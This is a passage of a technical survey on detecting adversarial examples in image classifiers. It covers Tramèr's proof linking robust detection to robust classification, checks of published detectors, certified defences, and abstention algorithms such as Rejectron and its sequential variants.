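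They then attacked both networks together, with thresholds that rejected about 5% of clean images. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, 51% to 58% of attacks succeeded on three datasets, including attacks of kinds the verifier hadn't trained on. The verifier did much better than the confidence and feature scores they tested in the same way. An L2 attack with a budget of 3.0 succeeded about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10.

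The L2 budget of 3.0 probably explains much of that difference. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.7, so the budget allows much larger changes than the verifier was trained on. STL-10 photographs are normally 96 by 96 pixels, and the same change gives a distance of about 5.2, so 3.0 is a comparatively small budget for them.

The verifier does far better against adaptive attacks than the retrained logit detector in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, which caught 2.9%. But it is an adversarially trained classifier that checks another classifier's answer, not a detector of some trait that adversarial images have and clean ones lack. Like other such classifiers, it is less accurate on clean images, with 85.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with 93.0% for the classifier it checks.

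## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier combines robust detection with robust classification, and Tramèr proved that the two are closely linked in general. Anyone with a detector robust to perturbations of size ε can turn it into a classifier that is equally robust to perturbations of size ε/2. The classifier may be far too slow to use, but it needs no extra training data. A claim about a detector's robustness therefore implies a claim about a classifier's, and researchers have a much better idea of how robust classifiers can be.

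### Risk with and without a detector

Let $f$ be a classifier that may also have a detector attached, in which case it returns either a label or the symbol $\bot$, meaning that it rejects the input. Let $x$ be a random clean input with true label $y$. The risk is the ordinary error rate:

$$R(f) = \Pr\big[f(x) \ne y\big]$$

A rejected clean input counts as an error here, because $\bot$ is not the right label.

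For a classifier without a detector, the robust risk at distance ε is the share of clean inputs that an attacker could turn into an error:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x') \ne y\big]$$

With a detector, rejecting an altered input is also acceptable. The robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \Pr\big[f(x) \ne y, \text{ or some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f(x') \notin \{y, \bot\}\big]$$

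Robust accuracy and robust accuracy with detection are each 1 minus the corresponding risk. Because of the condition on the clean input, a detector that rejects everything has a risk of 100%, even though it never mislabels an attacked image. Both definitions cover every perturbation within the budget, including ones that no attacker knows how to find.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has risk $\alpha$ and robust risk with detection $\beta$ at distance ε. Tramèr builds from it a classifier with risk at most $\alpha$ and robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, the classifier works as follows:

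1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for any input $x'$ within ε/2 of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of $x'$.
3. If there is no such input, guess at random.

To see why this works, take a clean input $x$ on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and let the attacker move it to some $\hat x$ at most ε/2 away. If the detector labels $\hat x$, the label must be right, because $\hat x$ is well within the detector's budget. If it rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may come across a different input $x'$ first. But by the triangle inequality,

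$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so $x'$ is also within the detector's budget, where it never gives a wrong label. Whatever the search finds has the label $y$.

The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every clean input where the detector is robust at ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on clean inputs, since it outputs the detector's label whenever the detector gives one.

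For example, suppose the inputs are numbers, and there are two clean inputs, 0 in class A and 10 in class B. A detector labels inputs from −1 to 1 as A, labels inputs from 9 to 11 as B, and rejects everything else. An attacker who can change an input by up to 8 can move the first input anywhere from −8 to 8, where the detector either outputs A or rejects, and the second anywhere from 2 to 18, where it either outputs B or rejects. The detector is therefore robust at ε = 8, and the new classifier should be robust at ε = 4. The table shows how the new classifier labels four inputs that the detector rejects.

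| Input | Range searched | Accepted inputs in that range | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 1, labelled A | A |
| 6 | 2 to 10 | 9 to 10, labelled B | B |
| 5 | 1 to 9 | 1, labelled A, and 9, labelled B | Either, depending on the search |
| 20 | 16 to 24 | None | Random guess |

The theorem guarantees the labels of inputs 4 and 6, which are each 4 away from a clean input, but not those of 5 and 20, which are farther than 4 from both clean inputs.

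The example also shows where the factor of two comes from. No classifier can be robust at a distance of 5, because the attacker could move both clean inputs to the point 5, which can have only one label. A detector can avoid this problem by rejecting that point. It fails only when the attacker can move one clean input into the region it accepts for the other class. That takes a distance of 9 here and can never take more than 10.

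Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. Flipping two bits can't turn either codeword into the other, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. But two flips can turn 000 into 110, which is closer to 111, so a receiver who picks the nearest codeword can correct only one error. A clean input is like a codeword, an adversarial example is like a message with errors, and the search for a nearby accepted input is like decoding.

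### Turning a classifier into a detector

Conversely, a defender with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it. For example, on the number line, a classifier that labels inputs below 5 as A and all others as B is robust at 4. The resulting detector labels inputs below 1 as A and inputs from 9 upwards as B, and rejects everything in between, so it is robust at 8.

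The proof uses the midpoint between the clean input and the attacked one. Suppose the attacker moves $x$ by at most ε to $\hat x$. The midpoint is within ε/2 of $x$, so a classifier that is robust on $x$ gives the midpoint the right label, $y$. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of $\hat x$, so if the detector accepts $\hat x$, then $\hat x$ has the same label as the midpoint, $y$.

Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof requires a midpoint between the clean image and the perturbed one. A midpoint always exists for the L2 and L∞ distances. If the distance is the number of changed pixels and ε is 1, however, there is no midpoint, because changing even one pixel moves an image farther than ε/2. Any classifier that labels the clean images correctly is then robust at ε/2, but the detector built from it never rejects an input, so the result fails.

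Unlike the first construction, this one reduces clean accuracy. The detector rejects a clean input whenever the classifier labels it correctly but isn't robust on it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. If the number line had a third clean input at 3, also in class A, the classifier would label it correctly, but the detector would reject it because the boundary at 5 is less than 4 away.

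The loss can be large on real images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, a leaderboard of robust classifiers tested with AutoAttack, has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. If those figures are accurate, the detector built from it would have 75.3% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, but it would also label only 75.3% of clean images correctly and reject at least 18% of them.

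### What "inefficient" means

Both constructions require a search for every input. To label a rejected CIFAR-10 image with ε/2 = 4/255, the classifier must search for an accepted image among all those whose colour values each differ from the original's by at most 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine options, so there are up to $9^{3072}$ candidates, or about $10^{2931}$. A gradient-based search is much faster but may miss an accepted image, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

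The construction uses the finished detector without further training, so the reduction preserves the number of training examples needed. Limits that apply to every classifier, however slow, therefore carry over to detectors. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for certain simple, normally distributed data, a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one. A detector robust to perturbations twice as large must also need more examples.

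Tramèr applies the same reasoning to a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that, on some tasks, an accurate classifier must have a high robust risk at a certain distance ε. He concludes that an accurate detector must have the same risk at ε/2, but the theorem supports this only at 2ε. The ε/2 claim fails in the number-line example, where no classifier is robust at 5 but the detector is robust at 8, far beyond 2.5.

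The theorem doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. People easily recognize slightly altered images, so robust classifiers presumably can exist. The theorem's significance depends on whether a slow classifier much more robust than any fast one would be surprising. Tramèr thinks it would be, because robustness seems to depend more on data than on computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it fails mainly on new images. The theorem's classifier also uses its extra computation only at test time, which ought to help less than unlimited computation during training.

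Later work supports the importance of data but suggests that computation matters too. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a network on only the original CIFAR-10 images and got 56.9% robust accuracy against PGD. Accuracy rose to 73.8% when images from a diffusion model made up nine tenths of the training data. With the generated images, a larger network and five times as much training raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 71.3% to 75.0%. Computation can also partly replace new photographs by generating training images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that, even with unlimited data, matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors.

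But all of that computation goes into training. To explain away a surprisingly good detector, we would need evidence that search at test time makes image classifiers much more robust.

### Checking fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but it has a simple lower bound:

$$1 - (\text{false positive rate} + \text{miss rate} + \text{clean error rate})$$

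This bound gave the 56% figure for Raghuram and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10. It is pessimistic because it counts some images twice, such as a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects. An AUROC alone isn't enough to compute the bound, which is one reason the check left out many detectors.

For 12 of the 14, the bound was higher than the robust accuracy that the best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached at half the budget. The table shows two of these 12 and one of the two exceptions.

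| Detector | Dataset and L∞ budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

So if the attacks that the Mahalanobis detector's designers tried were the strongest possible within 20/255, the designers had also found a way to build a classifier 22 percentage points more robust than the best one known, which they didn't claim. A simple statistic computed from an ordinary network's features is unlikely to produce such a large improvement, and it's much more likely that stronger attacks exist. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks.

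The excess was at least 11 points for nine of the 12 detectors, but it was 7 for Feinman and colleagues' (43% against 36%), 4 for Grosse and colleagues' and 2 for Yu and colleagues'. These smaller differences would not be very suspicious on their own.

A detector can also pass the check and still be useless. The result for Roth and colleagues' detector was plausible, but later attacks bypassed the detector completely. The check can therefore only expose implausible claims.

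### Comparison with newer classifiers

Classifiers have improved since this comparison, but none on RobustBench reaches the 81% robust accuracy implied by the Mahalanobis detector. The highest robust accuracy there is 75.3%, at a budget of 8/255. Leaderboards don't test classifiers at exactly half of these detectors' budgets, but robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every smaller perturbation. So no classifier there can exceed 75.3% at 10/255.

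The same reasoning applies to ImageNet. Bunzel gives the best robust accuracy as 62.1% at 4/255, so classifiers have not yet reached the 76% at 5/255 that Hendrycks and Gimpel's results imply. For CIFAR-10, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure, 76.6% at 8/255, using a randomized network. This is also below 81%, even though the budget is smaller.

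The leaderboard figures may be a little too high. The leading entries use *MeanSparse* (2024), which removes small variations in each feature around its average and so partly hides the gradients that attackers follow. In the paper's tests, attacks adapted to the method reduced robust accuracy slightly but left it well above that of the original classifiers. Without the method, the best CIFAR-10 classifier had 73.7% robust accuracy. Lowering the figures to correct for this would widen the gap to 81%.

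The check also applies to Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier. At 8/255, at least 51% of their adaptive attacks succeeded, so its robust accuracy with detection was at most 49%. This result is believable because classifiers already exceed 75% at 4/255, so it implies no breakthrough. It is also far below what the converse theorem would give. With an unlimited search, the best RobustBench classifier would give a detector with about 75% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255, twice the verifier's budget. Detectors could therefore improve a lot before they would imply better classifiers, but nobody knows how to do the search quickly.

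### Certified detectors

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find more errors. For each input it certifies, a certified defence provides a proof that no perturbation within the budget can cause an error. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs with such a proof, so true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

The certified results on CIFAR-10 closely match the factor of two. A classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) has a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255. By the converse theorem, this implies that a slow detector exists with 39% robust accuracy at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built a fast detector with a certified robust accuracy of 37% at that budget. When both budgets are doubled, the classifier reaches 33% at 8/255 and the detector reaches 32% at 16/255.

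A certified classifier can also serve as a detector by rejecting every input it can't certify. This avoids the impossible search, but it rejects more clean inputs, because the proof method sometimes fails on inputs where the classifier is robust.

Tramèr regards the match as further evidence that detectors can handle about twice the budget that classifiers can, and little more. The evidence is suggestive but comes from one classifier and one detector at two budgets. Tramèr acknowledges that the theorem is also less informative here, because more computation clearly helps with certification. Given enough time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. Researchers still certify CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, as in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), so certifying new detectors at 16/255 would allow a direct comparison.

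### Patches and limits on computation

The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which fails for some kinds of attack. The size of an adversarial patch, for example, is usually the number of pixels in the region it covers. Suppose one 4 by 4 patch changes the top left corner of a CIFAR-10 image and another the bottom right. Each patch covers 16 pixels, but the smallest rectangle that contains both covers all 1,024. The combined change is far more than the sum of the two, so this measure of size is not a metric.

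A weaker version of the argument still works. A second patch can undo the first, so the clean image is always one patch away from the attacked one. Any image the search finds is at most two patches away from the clean image. A detector that is robust to two patches therefore gives a classifier that is robust to one.

A more serious limit is that the definitions ignore how hard an attack is to find. Suppose every clean input carries a digital signature, and the detector rejects any input whose signature doesn't match its content. If the budget is large enough to change the signature, altered inputs with valid signatures exist, so the robust risk with detection may be very high. But an attacker can't forge a signature in any reasonable time, so the detector is secure in practice. The theorem doesn't turn this detector into a robust classifier, because an unlimited search could also find the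 forgeries. Garg and colleagues used signatures to construct a task where a classifier can withstand every efficient attacker but none can withstand an unlimited one.

For some artificial datasets, learning a robust classifier also takes an infeasible amount of computation. These datasets might still have an efficient robust detector, because the theorem would turn it only into a slow classifier, which doesn't contradict the infeasibility. Tramèr doubts that this matters for photographs, since human vision is both efficient and robust to small changes.

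Limits on computation can also favour the attacker. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes a task in which each input contains a public encryption key, a plain bit and an encrypted bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit. In natural inputs the two bits are the same, so a classifier can just read the plain one. An attacker picks the plain bit at random, so it differs from the correct label half the time.

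The natural source never produces inputs whose bits differ, so these inputs are OOD in the low-density sense, and anyone with the secret key could reject all of them. Without the key, distinguishing them from natural inputs would require breaking the encryption. If the encryption is secure, no efficient detector can reliably do this, and every efficient classifier is wrong on about half of the attacker's inputs. An input can therefore be OOD, with zero probability under the training distribution, and still be undetectable in practice. This doesn't contradict the link between detection and classification, because this setting has no perturbation budget.

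### Detection and mitigation

A defender who suspects an attack could try to compute a better answer instead of rejecting the input. Gluch and colleagues compare two defences against an attacker who may send any batch of inputs. In the first, the defender publishes a fixed model and uses a rule to flag suspicious inputs. In the second, the defender can also use a limited amount of extra computation to work out new answers after the batch arrives. They called these defences detection and mitigation in an earlier version of the paper.

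The first defence succeeds only if the model has a low error rate on natural inputs. Against every attacker with limited resources, the defence must also either answer most of the batch correctly or flag the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the defender must not raise an alarm on natural batches and must raise one whenever the model's error rate on a batch exceeds seven times the rate allowed on natural data.

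For classification, a defender who can mitigate can also detect, given enough computation to run both procedures. The defender computes a new label and compares it with the published model's label. An input has only one correct label, so if the two differ, at least one is wrong. If the new labels are mostly right, disagreements reveal the model's errors. Conversely, any successful detection defence already counts as mitigation, because a mitigating defender is also allowed to flag inputs.

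This argument fails for generative tasks, where one input can have many correct outputs. Two good summaries of the same article will usually differ, so a difference between them doesn't indicate an error. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task in which mitigation works but detection provably fails, assuming several cryptographic tools are secure.

Each input in this task records progress through a long computation whose steps must run one after another, and the number of completed steps is the input's level. A correct answer continues the computation from level $\ell$ to at least $\ell + \sqrt{\ell}$ and is itself a valid input. Half of the natural inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their level.

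Suppose the defender can run about a million steps during training. The attacker gives the model an input, then feeds each answer back in as the next input. If every answer is correct, the input's level passes a million after about 2,000 rounds. The model can't keep producing valid answers beyond the work done in training, so it must fail along the way. The attacker holds the key used to encrypt these inputs, so the attacker can check each answer and find the input where the model fails. The defender can't see that input's level, so to the defender it looks like any other encrypted input.

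A mitigating defender can answer correctly without knowing the level. The defender continues the computation from the input, using encryption that allows calculations on hidden data. For levels up to a million, about 1,000 more steps are enough to reach a correct answer, roughly a thousandth of the work of training. The defender still can't tell whether the published model's answer was wrong, because that answer could differ from the defender's and also be correct.

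In this task, detection is harder than giving the right answer, although researchers often turn to detection because it seems easier. But the construction is very artificial, and it doesn't show that detection is also harder in summarizing or other ordinary generative tasks.

It also proves that computation at test time can provide robustness that no published model of limited size can match, which bears on Tramèr's question about slow classifiers. The practical evidence is mixed. According to Gluch and colleagues, Zaremba and colleagues found that language models which reason before answering resist many attacks better when given more time, though some attacks distract them or make them reason less. Croce and colleagues tested defences that adapt to each input at test time and found that none was more robust than a fixed model against adaptive attacks, and all were slower to run.

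## Abstaining on arbitrary test inputs with a guarantee

Most of the results so far limit the attacker to small changes, but attackers often have no reason to be subtle. Spammers, for example, may cover part of an explicit image with a large coloured rectangle to get it past an automatic filter. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) therefore allow any test inputs, so adversarial examples become one kind of distribution shift, in the changed-process sense of OOD. Their learner gets labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, and it may abstain on any of the test inputs. They prove that it makes few mistakes and abstains on few ordinary inputs, provided that the true labelling rule is simple enough and stays the same.

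### Two measures of error

Let $P$ be the training distribution, $Q$ the test distribution and $f$ the true labelling rule. The learner outputs a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it accepts. Goldwasser and colleagues measure

$$\mathrm{err}_Q = \Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[h(x)\neq f(x) \text{ and } x\in S\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{rej}_P = \Pr_{x\sim P}\big[x\notin S\big]$$

So mistakes are counted on test inputs, but rejections only on inputs from the training distribution. Nobody can guarantee that few test inputs will be rejected, because they may be completely unlike the training data. The share of test inputs rejected is at most $\mathrm{rej}_P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. If an attacker replaces 30% of the inputs and the learner rejects 2% of ordinary ones,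 it rejects at most 32% of the total.

The learner needs both the option to abstain and the test batch. Without the option to abstain, it would have to guess on inputs far from the training data. If it chose $S$ without seeing the batch, an attacker could find one input that it accepts and mislabels, then send that input thousands of times. Each copy may look normal on its own, but the batch would reveal the suspicious cluster they form.

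The guarantee also covers an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier, the algorithm and the clean test inputs, and who can replace any number of those inputs. The learner chooses $S$ only after the attacker has finished.

### How Rejectron works

The algorithm, Rejectron, takes $n$ training inputs, $n$ test inputs and a tolerance $\epsilon$, which here is an error rate and not a perturbation budget. It works with a fixed class of classifiers, such as all linear ones:

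1. Fit a classifier $h$ to the labelled training data.
2. Find the rival classifier $c$ in the same class that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

More exactly, step 2 maximises the share of test inputs that are still accepted and on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, minus $n+1$ times the share of training inputs on which they disagree. A single disagreement on the training data subtracts $(n+1)/n$, which is more than the first term's maximum of 1.

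Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each classifier labels those at or above some threshold positive and the rest negative. The training inputs are the whole numbers 1 to 5, all negative, and 11 to 15, all positive. Rejectron picks a classifier $h$ with a threshold of 8, but the true threshold is 6.5. The test batch has four clean inputs, 2, 4, 12 and 14. The attacker has filled the other six places with 9, 40 and four copies of 7. The classifier $h$ gets the 7s wrong. Let $\epsilon = 0.15$.

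| Rival's threshold | Disagreements on test inputs | Disagreements on training inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 of 10 (the copies of 7) | 0 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 of 10 (the 9) | 0 of 10 | 0.1 |
| 15.5 | 3 of 10 (9, 12 and 14) | 5 of 10 | −5.2 |

The rival with threshold 6 scores highest, so Rejectron rejects all numbers from 6 up to 8. In the next round the best score is 0.1, which is below 0.15, so Rejectron stops. It has rejected all four mistakes and none of the clean inputs. It accepts the 9, although the training data don't determine its label, because one possible mistake in ten is within the tolerance.

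Rejectron also accepts the input 40, even though it is far from all the training data and any detector based on distance or density would flag it. Every threshold that fits the training data labels 40 positive, so there is no risk of a mistake. Rejectron rejects inputs whose labels are in doubt, rather than inputs that are OOD in the low-density sense.

The proof that few mistakes remain assumes that the true rule $f$ belongs to the class, so $f$ is a possible rival, and $f$ agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ were wrong on accepted inputs that made up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, $f$ would score above $\epsilon$, and Rejectron would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

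For thresholds, the learner could do without the batch by rejecting the whole gap between 5 and 11. That fails for slightly richer classes. Suppose each classifier labels one interval as positive and everything else as negative, and all the training inputs are negative. A short positive interval could then lie in any gap between training inputs, so a learner without the batch would have to reject nearly everything to rule out errors. Rejectron uses the batch to find which gaps contain many test inputs and rejects only those.

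### The guarantee and its size

Rejectron never rejects a training input, and clean test inputs come from the same distribution, so it should reject few of those too. This inference is safe only if the class of classifiers is not too flexible. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures this flexibility. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them, some classifier in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Thresholds have $d = 1$ because they can give a single number either label, but can't label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative.

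With probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the attacker does to the batch, the share of the batch that Rejectron accepts and mislabels and the share of clean inputs that it rejects are both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For thresholds with $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is about 5.4%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 400,000 training inputs and the same number of test inputs. In ordinary learning, where test inputs come from the training distribution, the error falls roughly as $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes.

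The bound is uninformative for large image classifiers. These can usually fit even random labels on their whole training set, so $d$ is at least about as large as $n$, and $\epsilon^*$ is then above 100%. The assumption of a perfect rule is also demanding. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of 1% on both distributions, then for some classes no algorithm can guarantee that mistakes and rejections add up to less than about 3.5%. The bounds proved for Rejectron in this case are far weaker, at about 30% for mistakes and 57% for rejections even with unlimited data.

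### The experiment

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simpler algorithm related to Rejectron on handwritten letters. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Half of each test set was more images of the same kind. In one test, the other half came from an attacker who found one misclassified image of each letter and sent 3,000 near copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 on a scale of 256. In the other test, the other half was capital letters.

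The method trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejected whatever looked most like a test image. With a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few mistakes on the ones it accepted, in both tests. They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but doesn't see the test batch. SelectiveNet did very well on the capitals, with an error rate of 0.8%, but had an error rate of 76.8% on the attacker's images. (The paper gives this figure for the whole test set, but half of that was ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet made almost no mistakes, so it probably refers to the altered half.)

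This shows that a batch can expose an attack that can't be detected from any single image. But thousands of copies of eight images are about the easiest attack for this kind of method to detect. An attacker who sent many different misclassified images would leave no such clusters, and a whole batch of attacked images can be hard to tell from a clean one, as the Carlini–Wagner images that passed the kernel two-sample test show. The experiment also used only one round, so it didn't test the full algorithm.

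### Why this doesn't contradict the hardness of detection

Tramèr's reduction starts with a detector fixed before the attack, whereas Rejectron fixes its rule afterwards, with a guarantee that covers only the batch it was given. Tramèr's slow classifier searches around a rejected image, and that search would probably end at an image outside the batch, where Rejectron's guarantee doesn't cover the label.

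If an attacker slightly perturbs every image, Rejectron can also satisfy its guarantee by rejecting the entire batch, which counts as no error by either measure as long as it would have accepted the originals. Tramèr's definition also lets a detector reject perturbed images without penalty, so the main difference is timing. A defender who published the set $S$ and kept using it would lose the protection, because the attacker could look for a remaining mistake and repeat it.

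Besides, a slow robust classifier would not be very surprising for a class that has a small VC dimension and contains a rule that makes no errors, but neither assumption is realistic for photographs.

### Making it efficient

Step 2 takes the most computation. Rejectron can treat it as an ordinary fitting problem by building an artificial dataset, in which each training input has the label $h$ gives it and counts $n+1$ times, while each accepted test input has the opposite label and counts once. The best rival is the classifier with the fewest errors on this dataset. But usually no classifier fits the dataset perfectly, and finding the one with the fewest errors can take an impractical amount of computation, even for linear classifiers. If the search misses the best rival, Rejectron may stop too early, and the limit on mistakes no longer holds.

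Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, showed that an easier kind of fitting is enough: "reliable" learning, in which false positives must be very rare but false negatives are tolerable. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first fits a classifier, then handles the inputs it labels negative separately from those it labels positive. Among the negatives, it looks for another classifier that selects many test inputs but almost no true negatives from the training data. It rejects the test inputs that this classifier selects, then repeats the search.

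The separation into positives and negatives is essential. Suppose the classifiers are lines through the origin, the training inputs are two opposite points $u$ and $-u$, and the test batch adds another opposite pair, $v$ and $-v$. The labels of $\pm u$ don't determine those of $\pm v$, so the learner should reject the new pair. But any line through the origin puts $v$ and $-v$ on opposite sides, so none can separate the new pair from the old one. The positive side contains only one point from each pair, and a line can separate those two points.

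Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any algorithm with Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee gives a reliable learner. So the two problems are about equally hard. They seem easier than fitting arbitrarily noisy data but harder than ordinary learning. For example, a rule that requires several yes-or-no features to all be present is easy to learn in the ordinary setting, but learning it with this guarantee would solve a problem about more complex logical formulas that had been open since 1984.

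In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) avoided this obstacle by assuming that the training inputs follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a standard normal. The test inputs can still be anything. Their method looks for a polynomial whose square is much larger on average over the test batch than over the training distribution. It then rejects the test inputs where the square exceeds a threshold, chosen so that nearly all the rejected inputs are outliers. It repeats these steps until it finds no such polynomial. A classifier fitted on the training data then works on the remaining test inputs.

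For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions with perfect labels, the running time is $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$, whereas earlier methods needed time exponential in some power of $d$. When no classifier in the class is perfect, the exponent grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$, which is 10,000 at an error rate of 10%. The algorithms therefore scale well as the dimension grows, but poorly as the permitted error shrinks. Natural photographs also don't follow a normal distribution.

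### Deciding one input at a time

Many systems must handle each input as it arrives and can't wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies this setting with an attacker who may insert any number of inputs. Abstaining counts as an error on a clean input but not on an inserted one. The learner has no test batch, but it is given the true label after each round.

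With thresholds, the learner can abstain whenever the thresholds that fit the data so far give the new input different labels. It then never makes a mistake, and over $T$ rounds it wrongly abstains at most $2\log T$ times on average, or about 18 times in 10,000 rounds. As with Rejectron, this is too cautious for intervals. The general algorithm therefore bases its decision on how much it would learn from a mistake. It tracks the probability that $k$ random clean inputs are shattered by the classifiers that still fit the data, and computes how much of that probability would remain under each possible label for the new input. If at least 60% would remain under both labels, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label that leaves more. A wrong prediction reduces the probability by at least 40%, which can't happen many times. In expectation, the algorithm makes at most $d^2\log T$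 mistakes and wrongly abstains at most $6d$ times.

To compute these probabilities, the learner must know the distribution of clean inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removes this requirement for every class with finite VC dimension $d$, but its guarantee is much weaker. Its algorithm, AbstainBoost, can be tuned so that mistakes and wrong abstentions both grow roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds. For a million rounds, that is about 32,000 of each, ignoring constants and a factor of $d^2$ for the abstentions.

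Yu and Blanchard prove that for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an attacker can force either about $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes or about $T^{1-\alpha}$ wrong abstentions, even when $d = 1$. The general result assumes that the attacker chooses all insertions in advance. For attackers who react to the learner's answers, Yu and Blanchard have guarantees only for some classes, including linear classifiers, and leave the general case open.

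### What rejection costs

All these guarantees let a classifier reject an altered input without penalty. But a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign may need a person to take over, even if its classifier could have read the sign correctly. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service can make small changes that trigger rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues add that rejections may fall mostly on groups of people who are missing from the training data, in which case they recommend collecting better data instead.

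*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) evaluates confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), which trains a network to be less confident on perturbed images so that a confidence threshold will reject them. On MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, some change of at most 0.02 per pixel made CCAT reject the image. The usual measure counts all of these rejections as successes.

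They propose charging for a rejection according to the size $r$ of the perturbation, with small perturbations costing most. The step loss is 1 if $r \le \alpha_0\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, where $\varepsilon$ is again the perturbation budget. The ramp loss falls gradually:

$$\ell(r) = \Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^t$$

The total robust loss is the average, over clean inputs, of the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. An accepted mistake has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of $\ell(r)$.

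Since applications differ in how serious a rejection is, Chen and colleagues also define a curve that plots an error rate against $\alpha$, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A clean input counts as an error if some perturbation within $\varepsilon$ causes an accepted mistake or some perturbation within $\alpha\varepsilon$ causes a rejection. The error rate is Tramèr's robust risk with detection at $\alpha = 0$ and the ordinary robust risk at $\alpha = 1$. The total loss for any such cost function is a weighted average of the curve.

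Their main theorem, for two classes, shows how much robustness this requires. Take a classifier without a reject option, and reject every input within $\delta\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary. The error at $\alpha$ is then at most the original classifier's robust risk at a distance of

$$\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\varepsilon,\;(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon\}$$

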